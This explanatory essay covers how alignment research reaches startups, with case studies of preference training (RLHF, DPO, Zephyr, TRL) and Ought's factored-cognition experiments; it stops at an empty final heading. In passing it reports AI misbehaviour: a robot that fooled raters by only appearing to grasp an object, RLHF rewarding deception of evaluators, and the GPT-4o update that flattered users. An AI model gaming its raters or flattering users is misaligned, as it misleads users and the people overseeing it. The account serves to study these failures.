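# Knowledge transfer between academic alignment research and commercial AI startups, and how to make it work

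## What is transferred, between whom, and by which routes

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including in conditions the systems did not encounter in training. It is done in universities, nonprofits and the largest AI companies. Many of the products that could use the results come from startups, which are young companies with few staff, limited money and an urgent need for customers. Knowledge transfer means getting a method, result or skill from the people who developed it to others who put it to use. "Academic" here includes nonprofits that publish their work, because they have much the same difficulty as university groups in getting companies to adopt it.

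Scholars who studied how laboratories and companies learn from one another, mostly in other industries and long before the present AI boom, found that the process depended heavily on personal contact. It was slower than it would be if a company's engineers could simply read published research and use it to improve the product.

### What alignment researchers produce, and who can use it

Alignment researchers produce methods, such as preference-based training, which trains a model on human or machine judgements of which of two answers is better. They also devise tests, including evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and red-teaming, an authorised attempt to make a system fail so that its developers can fix the failure. They write software tools, including some for interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. They make arguments, such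 as reasons to expect a model to behave differently in use than it did under test, and these can change what a company builds. Finally, they train people, who leave with skills that no document fully describes.

The people who publish AI research are often not the people who build the leading models. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, academia accounted for 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, industry for 11.5% and nonprofits for 4.6%. But of the 95 notable models that the research organisation Epoch AI listed for 2025, companies produced 87 on their own and academic groups produced one. Epoch AI selects the models by hand, so the list is not a full count. These figures also cover AI in general, and the split may be less lopsided in alignment because the large companies employ alignment researchers too.

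Recipients differ mainly in how much of a model they can access. A founder starts a company around an idea, often from their own research, and needs a working method and customers who will pay for it. A product team builds on another company's model, usually through an API, an interface that accepts a request and returns the model's answer. The team can rewrite the model's instructions, filter its inputs and outputs, and test the result, but usually cannot inspect the internal computations or repeat the training. This position is common. Stanford HAI counts 45 of the 95 notable models as available through an API, the most common form of release, and reports that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95.

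Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general models, and their staff can change any part of the system. If a new alignment method requires retraining, a frontier developer can apply it directly. A product team that rents a model has to either wait for the developer to adopt the method or switch to a model with open weights, whose parameters anyone can download. Much alignment knowledge may therefore reach startups only indirectly, built into the models they rent.

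### Why reading the paper is seldom enough

Tacit knowledge is know-how that the inventors have but the published paper does not convey. The best-known field study of it concerns a new type of high-pressure gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in early 1970. In the summer of 1971, the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports interviews at all seven and at five North American laboratories. The laser suited his purpose because he could easily tell whether a laboratory had succeeded by whether its device produced a beam.

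Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one working, or had taken on someone from such a laboratory. Of the twelve links he traced between laboratories, four involved a person moving for a long period. Some of the omissions in the literature were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that an article contains enough to prove the achievement but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

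Much of it was not deliberate, because the source laboratories did not know which features mattered. One of them supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that followed this advice could not overcome the difficulties. Meanwhile, another British group had filed the shapes roughly from templates and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins said that people who worked from the circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead from it to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Visitors to a working laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

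*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) credits the physical chemist Michael Polanyi with introducing the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge. Its example is the quality factor of sapphire, a measure of how little energy a vibrating crystal loses. Russian physicists had measured it some twenty years before Western laboratories succeeded in repeating the measurement, in the summer of 1999. Collins attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not been passed on.

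These cases come from experimental physics, and software differs in an important way because it can be copied exactly for free. If an alignment paper is released with its code, a reader does not have to guess implementation details the way a physicist might have to guess the shape of the electrodes. The reader may still have to guess how the researchers chose their examples, what they tried without success, and what a good result looks like halfway through.

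Absorptive capacity, a term Cohen and Levinthal introduced in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), is the receiving firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. They cite, among other evidence, an experiment in which programming students who already knew Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. On their account, people need sustained practice because brief exposure does little. Firms that do their own research are better at using other people's, so absorptive capacity grows as a by-product of a firm's own work. A firm that neglects a field early may be unable to catch up later.

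Hiring one expert solves only part of the problem. Cohen and Levinthal describe "gatekeepers" who follow outside developments and translate them for colleagues, but point out that the colleagues need enough background to understand them. They advise exposing a fairly broad range of staff to outside developments when a field changes fast and nobody can predict where in the firm new information will be useful. That advice fits AI well, though it is expensive for a very small company.

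Suppose a ten-person startup sells an assistant that answers questions about insurance policies. An engineer there reads a paper on detecting deceptive outputs, meaning answers that a model gives although its internal computations indicate that they are false. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input and scores each answer. The startup can't use the probe with its current model, which it rents through an API that returns only text. The team switches to an open-weights model and downloads the paper's code, which runs correctly on the researchers' own model and questions. To use the probe for insurance, the team needs new training examples, and someone has to decide which false answers are deceptive and which are honest mistakes. The researchers learned to make that distinction over months of reading outputs, but the paper covers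 it in only one paragraph.

The next difficulty is that deceptive answers may be much rarer in the product than in the test set, which makes more of the probe's flags wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that the probe catches 90% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, about 98 of every 100 flags are correct. In the product, perhaps one answer in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of 100,000 answers, the probe then catches 90 of the 100 deceptive ones but also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 honest ones, so only about one flag in 23 is correct. A researcher who has deployed such a detector would expect this and set the threshold differently, or use the score only to choose answers for a human to check. The startup's engineers get mostly false alarms, and because none of them has trained a probe before, they cannot tell whether the method or their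 own work is at fault. Collins heard of a British group in the same position, which built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not explain why it failed, and gave up.

### The routes, and what each leaves behind

Papers and open code reach the most people at the lowest cost. They transfer an idea and a demonstration that it worked at least once. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) compares roughly 9,250 AI studies with public papers and code, about four-fifths of them by purely academic teams. Repositories with industrial authors more often contained documentation and worked examples, which help outsiders use the code, whereas academics tended to treat code as a supplement to the paper. Academic teams maintained their code about as well as companies did and answered reported problems somewhat faster. Teams that mixed academic and industrial authors had more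 success with both papers and code than purely academic ones. Collaboration may not be the reason, since their topics also resembled those of industry and companies may choose strong partners. The sample covers broad fields such as computer vision and language processing, not alignment in particular.

A researcher who changes jobs brings tacit knowledge to the new employer and raises its absorptive capacity. Colleagues who knew the rest of the method stay behind, as do the old employer's data and computing equipment. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes the network of people across frontier AI organisations as small and dense, and treats movement within it as a mechanism of knowledge transfer. It traces the lineage of nearly every significant frontier model through OpenAI, which had drawn much of its staff from Google Brain, a research group at Google. A startup outside that network has fewer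 contacts to learn from.

A spin-out is a company formed to commercialise work from a university or nonprofit, usually with some of its staff or intellectual property. A working group can move together, so this route preserves more tacit knowledge than a single hire. The parent organisation keeps whatever it does not license or sell, and the founders give up some freedom to pursue questions that no customer is asking. Some founders make the company a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. They hope this will help it resist mission drift, the gradual shift of an organisation's effort away from its founding purpose, often towards what pays. However, the directors still decide how much weight to give the public purpose.

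Under a contract, a company pays researchers for a defined piece of work, such as red-teaming a model before release. In a pilot, a customer tries a method or tool for a limited time, often with a few users. The customer gets the result and the advice that comes with it. Similarly, the laser laboratories published papers for everyone, but gave engineers' drawings and continuing consultancy to the firms that licensed their patents. The skill mostly remains with the supplier, so when a contract ends, the client may have a report but nobody who can repeat the work. Confidentiality clauses can also prevent the researchers from publishing what they learned about the client's system.

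An acquisition transfers more in a single step than any other route, because the buyer takes over the other company's staff, code and intellectual property together. Its success depends on the acquired staff staying, since their tacit knowledge leaves with them, and on the buyer's own engineers being able and willing to take up the work. Cohen and Levinthal warn that a group whose members all share the same specialised language can become closed to outside ideas, which is known as the "not-invented-here" syndrome. The acquired company may also lose its earlier customers and any independent research programme.

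Founder programmes take people who might start a company, often researchers, and give them some mix of training, money, mentors and introductions. The knowledge moves mostly from business to research, and includes how to find a customer, set a price, hire and raise funds. The founder has to bring the alignment method or find it elsewhere. The programme can supply contacts, though, and Cohen and Levinthal count knowing who has useful expertise as part of absorptive capacity.

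Competition interferes with all these routes. Most British universities in the laser study did not help one another, and when Collins told one laboratory about usable progress at another, nobody there followed it up. Scientists described answering a visitor's questions while volunteering nothing else, so the visitor left without the facts he had not known to ask about. The most open British laboratory was the one furthest ahead, which had the least to fear from rivals. A startup that sells a safety tool has stronger reasons to withhold information than a physics department does.

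### Researchers moving to industry, and knowledge moving back

Public statistics on the movement of people cover AI as a whole. For the United States and Canada, Stanford HAI uses a yearly survey of computing departments to record where new AI PhDs take jobs:

| Year | To industry | To academia | All new AI PhDs counted | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 154 | 49% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 362 | 77% |
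| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 442 | 65% |

The share of graduates going to industry has fallen by twelve percentage points since its peak in 2022, but companies still hired slightly more new PhDs in 2024 than in 2022. Nearly all of the growth was in academic posts. (The industry share for 2024 is 62.75% if the total includes graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in other situations.) Stanford HAI concludes that the figures challenge the idea of a "brain drain" from universities. They do show that the often-repeated claim that 70% of new AI doctorates go to industry, which Houssard takes from earlier work, is out of date. But they cover only first jobs, so they exclude later moves, such as a professor leaving for a company or a graduate leaving an academic post after two years.

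For later moves, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) cites a study of publication records in which 25% of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry. None of these sources separates alignment researchers from other AI researchers, or startups from large companies, so there is no reliable public count of the moves that matter most here, academic alignment researchers joining startups.

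Knowledge also travels from companies back to research, through papers, released models and joint projects. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an analysis of papers at leading conferences, found that the share written jointly by academic and industrial authors was flat from 2010 to 2017 and then rose until about 2021. Companies may have become less open since then. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of empirical papers with an industry author at five AI conferences was higher in 2024 than in 2014, but notably lower than at its peak between 2018 and 2021. It suggests that companies may now publish mainly what no longer gives them a competitive edge. Stanford HAI reports that industry alone produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2022, but only six of the top 100 of 2024. If companies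 are publishing less of what they learn, academic alignment researchers will find it harder to know which problems arise in real products.

### Four stages of success

A company that "uses alignment research" may be doing anything from running a reading group to achieving a measured fall in accidents. This range has four stages, and each requires different evidence.

| Stage | What people have done | Evidence that would show it |
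|---|---|---|
| Known | Staff can explain the idea and why it might matter to their product | A talk, a design document, a citation in company material |
| Tried | Staff have run it on their own system and looked at the result | A pilot or test report, including one that records failure |
| In regular use | Staff or customers rely on it in ordinary work | Usage over time, renewed contracts, a fixed place in the release process |
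| Shown to reduce a harm | Somebody has compared outcomes with and without it and found fewer or smaller harms | A controlled comparison, preferably by people with no stake in the answer |

The insurance startup stopped at "tried". If its engineers had called the authors and set a better threshold, the startup might have used the detector regularly, and its website could truthfully have said that every answer passes through a deception detector. Readers would still not know whether customers received fewer deceptive answers.

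Most public evidence about alignment ideas in companies establishes regular use at most. Customer lists, download counts and case studies written by the seller can show that people use a product, but none of them includes a comparison. A funding round shows that investors believed in the company, but it does not establish any of the four stages.

Evidence of reduced harm is scarce partly because it is difficult to produce. To find out whether the detector halves the rate of deceptive answers from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, the startup would need about 47,000 answers with the detector and as many without it, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of finding a real effect. Somebody would also have to establish, without relying on the detector, which of those answers were deceptive. Collins ran into a similar problem after his laser study. He told Physics Today that a working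 laser could make the laboratory wall smoke. But when he studied early gravitational-wave detectors, he could not tell whether any of them worked, because the physicists themselves disagreed about it.

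## Preference-based training: a published method that product teams could copy

Preference-based training is probably the alignment method that companies have adopted most widely. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to write answers that the second scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that the approach worked with modern neural networks. A Stanford group later simplified it, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and software, released free code for the simplified version. Product teams could then use it without hiring the inventors, which is not true of every alignment method.

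### From video clips to a commercial assistant

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to act in ways that earn more. Somebody has to write the rule that assigns the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot scrambling an egg. A programmer could write a simple rule that approximates the goal, but the robot might satisfy the rule without doing what anyone wanted. Christiano and colleagues looked for a method that would work when people can recognise good behaviour but cannot specify or demonstrate it.

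Their solution was to have a person watch two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each lasting one to two seconds, and choose the better one. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict these choices, and its predictions replaced the missing reward. With 700 comparisons per task, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robotics. Atari games needed 5,500 comparisons and gave mixed results. The system beat ordinary reinforcement learning at one driving game but never got past the first level of Q*bert. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do repeated backflips, for which no reward rule existed, with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. They estimated that an Atari experiment cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage.

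People had to keep judging while the system learned. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the reward model could capture only part of the goal. For example, the agent that played Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies went on almost without end.

Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the approach to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI already sold through an API. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of internet text, so it often continued an instruction instead of following it. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts. They also ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts, four to nine answers at a time, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. OpenAI used a further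 31,000 prompts from customers for reinforcement learning and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. On tasks that called for using only the information supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. InstructGPT also wrote about 25% less toxic text when prompted to be respectful, but it did no better on tests of social bias. OpenAI ran these comparisons itself, mostly with its own contractors as judges, though a separate group who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

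Ouyang and colleagues also warned that developers might not adopt an alignment technique if it made models much less capable, a loss which they called an "alignment tax". InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, but they recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text back in. The final run used less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3's original training had required. Customers therefore had a reason to want the model even if they did not care about alignment, because people clearly preferred it and it added little cost.

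### How the pipeline works, and why it was hard for a small company

The developer first trains the model to imitate good answers, a step known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The reward model comes next. It gives every answer a number, r, and the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, converts two such numbers into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r of A) / (exp(r of A) + exp(r of B))

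If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same result because only the difference counts. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work similarly. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it until the formula assigns high probabilities to the choices people made.

In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For each answer, the algorithm tries to increase

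r − β × ln(p / p₀)

where p is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, p₀ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate because nobody ever judged anything like it.

A small company would have struggled with most of this. It would have needed to find and organise people to make the comparisons. OpenAI screened its contractors, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room, yet two contractors still agreed only about 73% of the time. The training also involves four models: the one being trained, a frozen copy of the starting model, the reward model, and a value function, which estimates the expected reward to make learning steadier. The model being trained has to generate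 new answers throughout, which is slow and expensive.

Even teams with enough hardware could fail. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, tested a public model that a well-known open-source group had trained with PPO on dialogues published by Anthropic. They could not find a prompt or a sampling setting that made it better than an untuned base model. The algorithm and the data were public, so the group probably lacked tacit knowledge of how to run the training well.

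### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov and colleagues, who worked at Stanford, found a way to do without the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), starts from the same goal of a high reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Earlier researchers had already worked out which model achieves that goal best. It gives each answer the probability

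p = p₀ × exp(r / β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible answers to the prompt add up to 1. Nobody can calculate it in practice because there are too many possible answers. But the equation can be turned round to express the reward in terms of the probabilities:

r = β × ln(p / p₀) + β × ln Z

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The remaining formula predicts human choices from the probabilities that the language models assign to the two answers. A developer can therefore fit the language model directly to the comparisons, in the same way as they would have fitted a reward model. For one comparison, the quantity to reduce is

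loss = −ln σ(β × (a − b))

Here a is ln(p / p₀) for the preferred answer and b is ln(p / p₀) for the other one. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability.

Suppose β is 0.1, a is +2 and b is −1. The model in training is then about 7.4 times as likely as the starting model to write the preferred answer and about 0.37 times as likely to write the other. The difference between a and b is 3, and 3 times β is 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is about 0.574, the loss is −ln 0.574, or about 0.554. The loss was 0.693 at the start of training, when a and b were both zero, so the model has improved on this pair. If a were −1 and b were +2, the loss would be 0.854.

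Pairs that the model ranks wrongly also have more influence on the next update. In the example, the pair's weight is 0.426 when the model ranks the answers correctly and 0.574 when it ranks them wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

The calculation needs only four probabilities for each pair, two from the model in training and two from the starting model. The model generates no text during training, and the procedure looks much like the supervised fine-tuning that many engineers already knew.

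The Stanford group tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In one task, the models summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. It preferred DPO's summaries about 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time at PPO's best setting. When people compared the two methods, they preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. These margins are modest, and GPT-4's judgments changed with the wording of its instructions. For a small team, it probably mattered more that DPO achieved these results with almost no tuning.

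DPO has a weakness that the Pong experiment had already exposed. It usually learns from a fixed set of comparisons, which may not cover the kinds of answer the model starts to write as it changes. The penalty limits how far the model moves, but Rafailov and colleagues left open how much DPO models might over-optimise, meaning they score better on the training objective while their answers get worse.

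### How open software carried the method to product teams

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching et al., 2023), published in October 2023, five months after the Stanford paper, describes a chat model built with DPO at Hugging Face. None of the team had co-written the DPO paper. They started with Mistral 7B, an open-weights model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it to imitate about 200,000 dialogues generated by an OpenAI model. For the comparisons, they used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers scored by GPT-4. They treated the highest-scoring answer as preferred and one of the other three, picked at random, as rejected.

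This removed the need for contractors. It also made training cheap. A typical run took two to four hours on 16 Nvidia A100 processors, or 32 to 64 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour, one run would cost $64 to $128, although a team would usually need several.

Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 grades. Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained with human feedback, scored 6.86. Zephyr scored below OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo (7.94) and was much weaker at mathematics and coding. GPT-4 also supplied the preferences that Zephyr learned from, so its score may partly reflect a closer match to those preferences.

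Tunstall and colleagues released the model, data, code and tutorials, and described what had gone wrong. An early version of the model used capital letters incorrectly and began answers with a disclaimer that it had no personal experiences, even when asked how to clean a car. They fixed this by filtering the training dialogues. They also reported that DPO failed badly if they skipped supervised fine-tuning. A newcomer would otherwise have had to discover these problems alone or ask someone who had done it before.

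They trained Zephyr with TRL, Hugging Face's open library for this kind of training. An engineer supplies a model, a file of comparisons and some settings, and the library calculates the loss and updates the model. The *TRL* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, still lists DPO among the library's three main methods. TRL reached version 1 in March 2026, according to Hugging Face's *TRL* documentation. Halfbuilt, a software blog, put its downloads at 3 million a month, roughly eight times those of three competing libraries combined. This figure doesn't measure how many companies use DPO, because it includes downloads by automated systems and covers every method in the library.

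Companies and universities both contributed to this chain. OpenAI and DeepMind published the early research, and Stanford's experiments used 170,000 dialogues that Anthropic had released. Hugging Face then combined Stanford's loss function with other groups' models and data. Each group could test the previous one's work directly because the models, data or code were public.

### Recipes and services in 2025 and 2026

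A small company that wanted to do its own preference training in 2025 had two main options: run open software on an open-weights model or pay for a hosted service. Open software offered several methods. DPO needs comparisons, but a newer method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores several sampled answers to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO for its reasoning model R1. ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in a single step. A teaching page from VIPS compares these methods and lists two tools, Unsloth and Axolotl, that are built on TRL and make it faster or easier to configure.

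| Recipe | What the company must supply | What the training does |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Prompts with good answers | Imitates the answers |
| DPO | Prompts with a preferred answer and a weaker one | Makes the preferred answer relatively more likely |
| ORPO | The same pairs as DPO | Combines imitation and preference training |
| GRPO | Prompts and a way to score answers | Reinforces the better answers in each sampled group |

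Hosted services made DPO simpler still. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* guide describes a service in which a customer uploads a file of prompts, each with a preferred answer and a weaker one. The customer can set β between 0 and 2 or let OpenAI choose it. OpenAI recommends DPO for tone, style and summaries, with supervised fine-tuning first. It also tests each tuned model for 13 kinds of harmful output and blocks models that fail too often. Microsoft added DPO for the same GPT-4.1 models in June 2025 (AliciaFrame, 2025) and later published a guide to using it.

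OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, on May 7, 2026 it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On July 2 it also excluded those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027, and can use a tuned model only until OpenAI retires its base model. The retirement date for GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model that the service could train with DPO, is October 23, 2026. OpenAI recommends GPT-5.4 nano as the replacement, but its DPO guide does not list that model, so customers may be unable to repeat the training on it.

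Tessl, a software vendor, links the closure to better general models, which reduce the need for fine-tuning, and notes that OpenAI had recommended fine-tuning to businesses only a year earlier. A customer in the OpenAI developer forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* suspected that OpenAI wanted to save money. A startup that learned the method through OpenAI's service cannot simply take its tuned model elsewhere, whereas one that used TRL keeps the model and the code.

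None of these sources records how many small companies chose each option. Most startups that rent a model probably do no preference training of their own and rely on the frontier developer's. DPO and similar methods matter more to companies that run open-weights models, which some do to control costs or keep customers' data on their own machines.

### What the method left unsolved

Companies adopted preference-based training mainly because it made products more helpful. Tunstall and colleagues said they had aimed for helpfulness and had not considered whether Zephyr would produce harmful output or illegal advice. OpenAI told developers that the main reasons to fine-tune a model were better performance on a specific task and greater efficiency. Ouyang and colleagues had observed in a footnote that companies often fine-tune models on human data, but usually to suit their own use case rather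 than to advance the alignment of general-purpose models.

Helpfulness is still part of alignment in the ordinary sense, because a model that follows instructions and invents fewer facts is closer to what its users intend. The method also has a direct before-and-after comparison to support it, which few alignment methods do. But InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions too. During training, OpenAI's contractors prioritized helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness when these conflicted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their work did not directly address problems that would arise only with systems more capable than people.

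Supervising work that people cannot judge reliably is a harder problem, and it appeared in the first experiments. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a post about the 2017 research, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The people watching chose the clips that looked right. The researchers solved this case by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to see. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a post about later theoretical work, describes the general problem that RLHF can encourage an AI to do bad things that look better to evaluators than they are.

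Preference training can greatly amplify raters' mistakes. Suppose an assistant can give either a confident wrong answer or a cautious correct one to an insurance question. The raters do not know the policy, and 60% of them prefer the wrong answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the wrong answer's reward is then higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.405. With β at 0.1, the ideal solution to the training problem multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by exp(0.405 / 0.1), or about 58. A model that initially gave the two answers equally often would end up giving the wrong one about 98% of the time. Real training usually stops short of this solution, and other examples may shift the model toward the correct answer. DPO is simpler than RLHF but has the same ideal solution, so it does not correct the raters' mistake.

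User ratings can mislead even an experienced developer, as happened to OpenAI with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2025. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI had noticed a problem by April 27 and changed the model's instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

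In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the causes. In its first statement, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

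Many of these users could probably have recognised flattery if asked about it. But a thumbs-up records only whether they liked an answer at that moment, not whether the advice served them well a week later. Ouyang and colleagues had warned of a related conflict in 2022, that a customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which may not be what those people want.

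Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the standard tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. OpenAI released the update on the strength of those results and later called this the wrong decision. It had researchers working on related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not yet made their work part of its pre-release checks, none of which measured flattery. Knowledge had not passed from one group to another even within a single company. OpenAI said that it would add tests for flattery and treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a launch, even when user trials look good.

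A startup that turns its customers' ratings into DPO pairs can make the same mistake with far fewer resources. TRL will train on the pairs regardless of what behavior they reward, so the startup has to write its own test for flattery and find people who will notice when the model seems slightly off.

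## Ought and Elicit: from a research programme on reasoning to a research assistant

Preference-based training is unreliable when raters cannot judge the answers. Ought, a US nonprofit, tried to solve this problem by having people check the steps that lead to an answer. Its experiments had mixed results. In 2023 most of its staff moved to a new company to develop Elicit, a tool that finds scientific papers and answers questions about them.

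### Splitting a question into parts that people can check

In his 2018 talk *Factored Cognition*, Ought's founder Andreas Stuhlmüller argued that developers who train a system in the ordinary way, by rewarding only results, can see whether it succeeds but not what it is trying to do. He proposed supervising the reasoning as well. People would write down their thinking in small steps, and a model would learn to imitate those steps. Any bad outcome would then have to come from a series of steps that people had endorsed. He said this was far from a guarantee of good behaviour, but a much better starting point.

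Factored cognition means splitting a hard question into small tasks for people who mostly do not know the whole question. Each person receives one question and can answer it, take notes or send sub-questions to other people, who can split them again. Everyone works for a short time, such as 15 minutes, so that nobody builds up knowledge that is missing from the written record.

Ought's *Factored Cognition* project page illustrates what this might achieve with the example of a person who has 15 minutes and 100 equally able assistants, each with 15 minutes of their own. If each assistant had 100 more, the group would have about 2,500 hours, more than one person works in a year. The plan followed a proposal by Paul Christiano, who had also led the 2017 research on preference-based training. Developers would train a model to imitate the group, use copies of it as the next group's assistants,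 and repeat.

Ought's main test used film reviews. One claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. An expert who had read the review split this into four smaller claims: that the reviewer emphasised what the film said about Chinese history, emphasised its criticism of communism, described the political reaction to it, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. For each smaller claim, a judge who had not read the review saw a few short quotations and decided whether they supported it. Another judge assumed that all four were true and decided whether the main claim followed. A second expert could add quotations to undermine any weak step. The main claim passed only if the judges accepted every step, and none of them had to read the whole review.

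### What the experiments found

Ought first tried a simpler arrangement, described by Goldhaber and Evans in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, in which programmers tried to solve mathematical puzzles in relay. Each of 103 volunteers worked on a puzzle for ten minutes and then passed the notes and code to somebody new. They started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. A volunteer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle, although the team ran no rigorous comparison. On one puzzle, a wrong line of code was still there at the end of a chain of 41 people, probably because nobody could understand the whole program in ten minutes.

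A participant recalled making the most progress when the previous player had left a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. At other times the notes ran to ten pages and took the full ten minutes to read. A member of the team later said the experiment had not been very informative, because the puzzles, the players or the software could have been to blame.

The film-review experiment was more careful. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) analysed 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, using 2,722 judgments and at least four judges for each step. Judges who saw a claim without evidence did no better than chance. When they saw the arguments one step at a time, the method accepted ten of the true claims and only one of the false ones. This made it right 69% of the time, compared with 51% for calling every claim false.

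This looks encouraging because Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, but it chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data. Under that rule, a step passed if its most sceptical judge (roughly speaking) thought it at least 23% likely to be valid. When Ought instead required the median judge to think a step at least 75% likely to be valid, accuracy fell to 55%. Simpler arguments, with quotations but no smaller claims, reached 65%, and Ought could not show that the extra level of claims helped, even though the method was supposed to handle harder questions by adding levels.

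The judges disagreed widely, and on average they rated most of the false claims as more likely true than false. The claim about the Chinese film was false because the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The judges did not notice that the evidence for the part about politics was missing, and the second expert could not point this out because rebuttals had to be quotations and no quotation stated the flaw.

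Splitting the work could also remove context that a judge needed. Another false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and in the supporting quotations the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". The rest of the review made clear that they were immature adults, but the clues were scattered and hard to fit into a short quotation, so even a careful judge could easily get this wrong.

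Ought called the work exploratory, noted that its own employees had written the claims, and proposed trying larger trees of claims and simpler tasks. A reader of the forum post *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* later said that the findings did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the further experiments. Ought's project page lists no later experiments with human judges. The next entries, from September 2022, are a tutorial and a software tool for writing programs that combine many calls to a language model.

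### What entered the product

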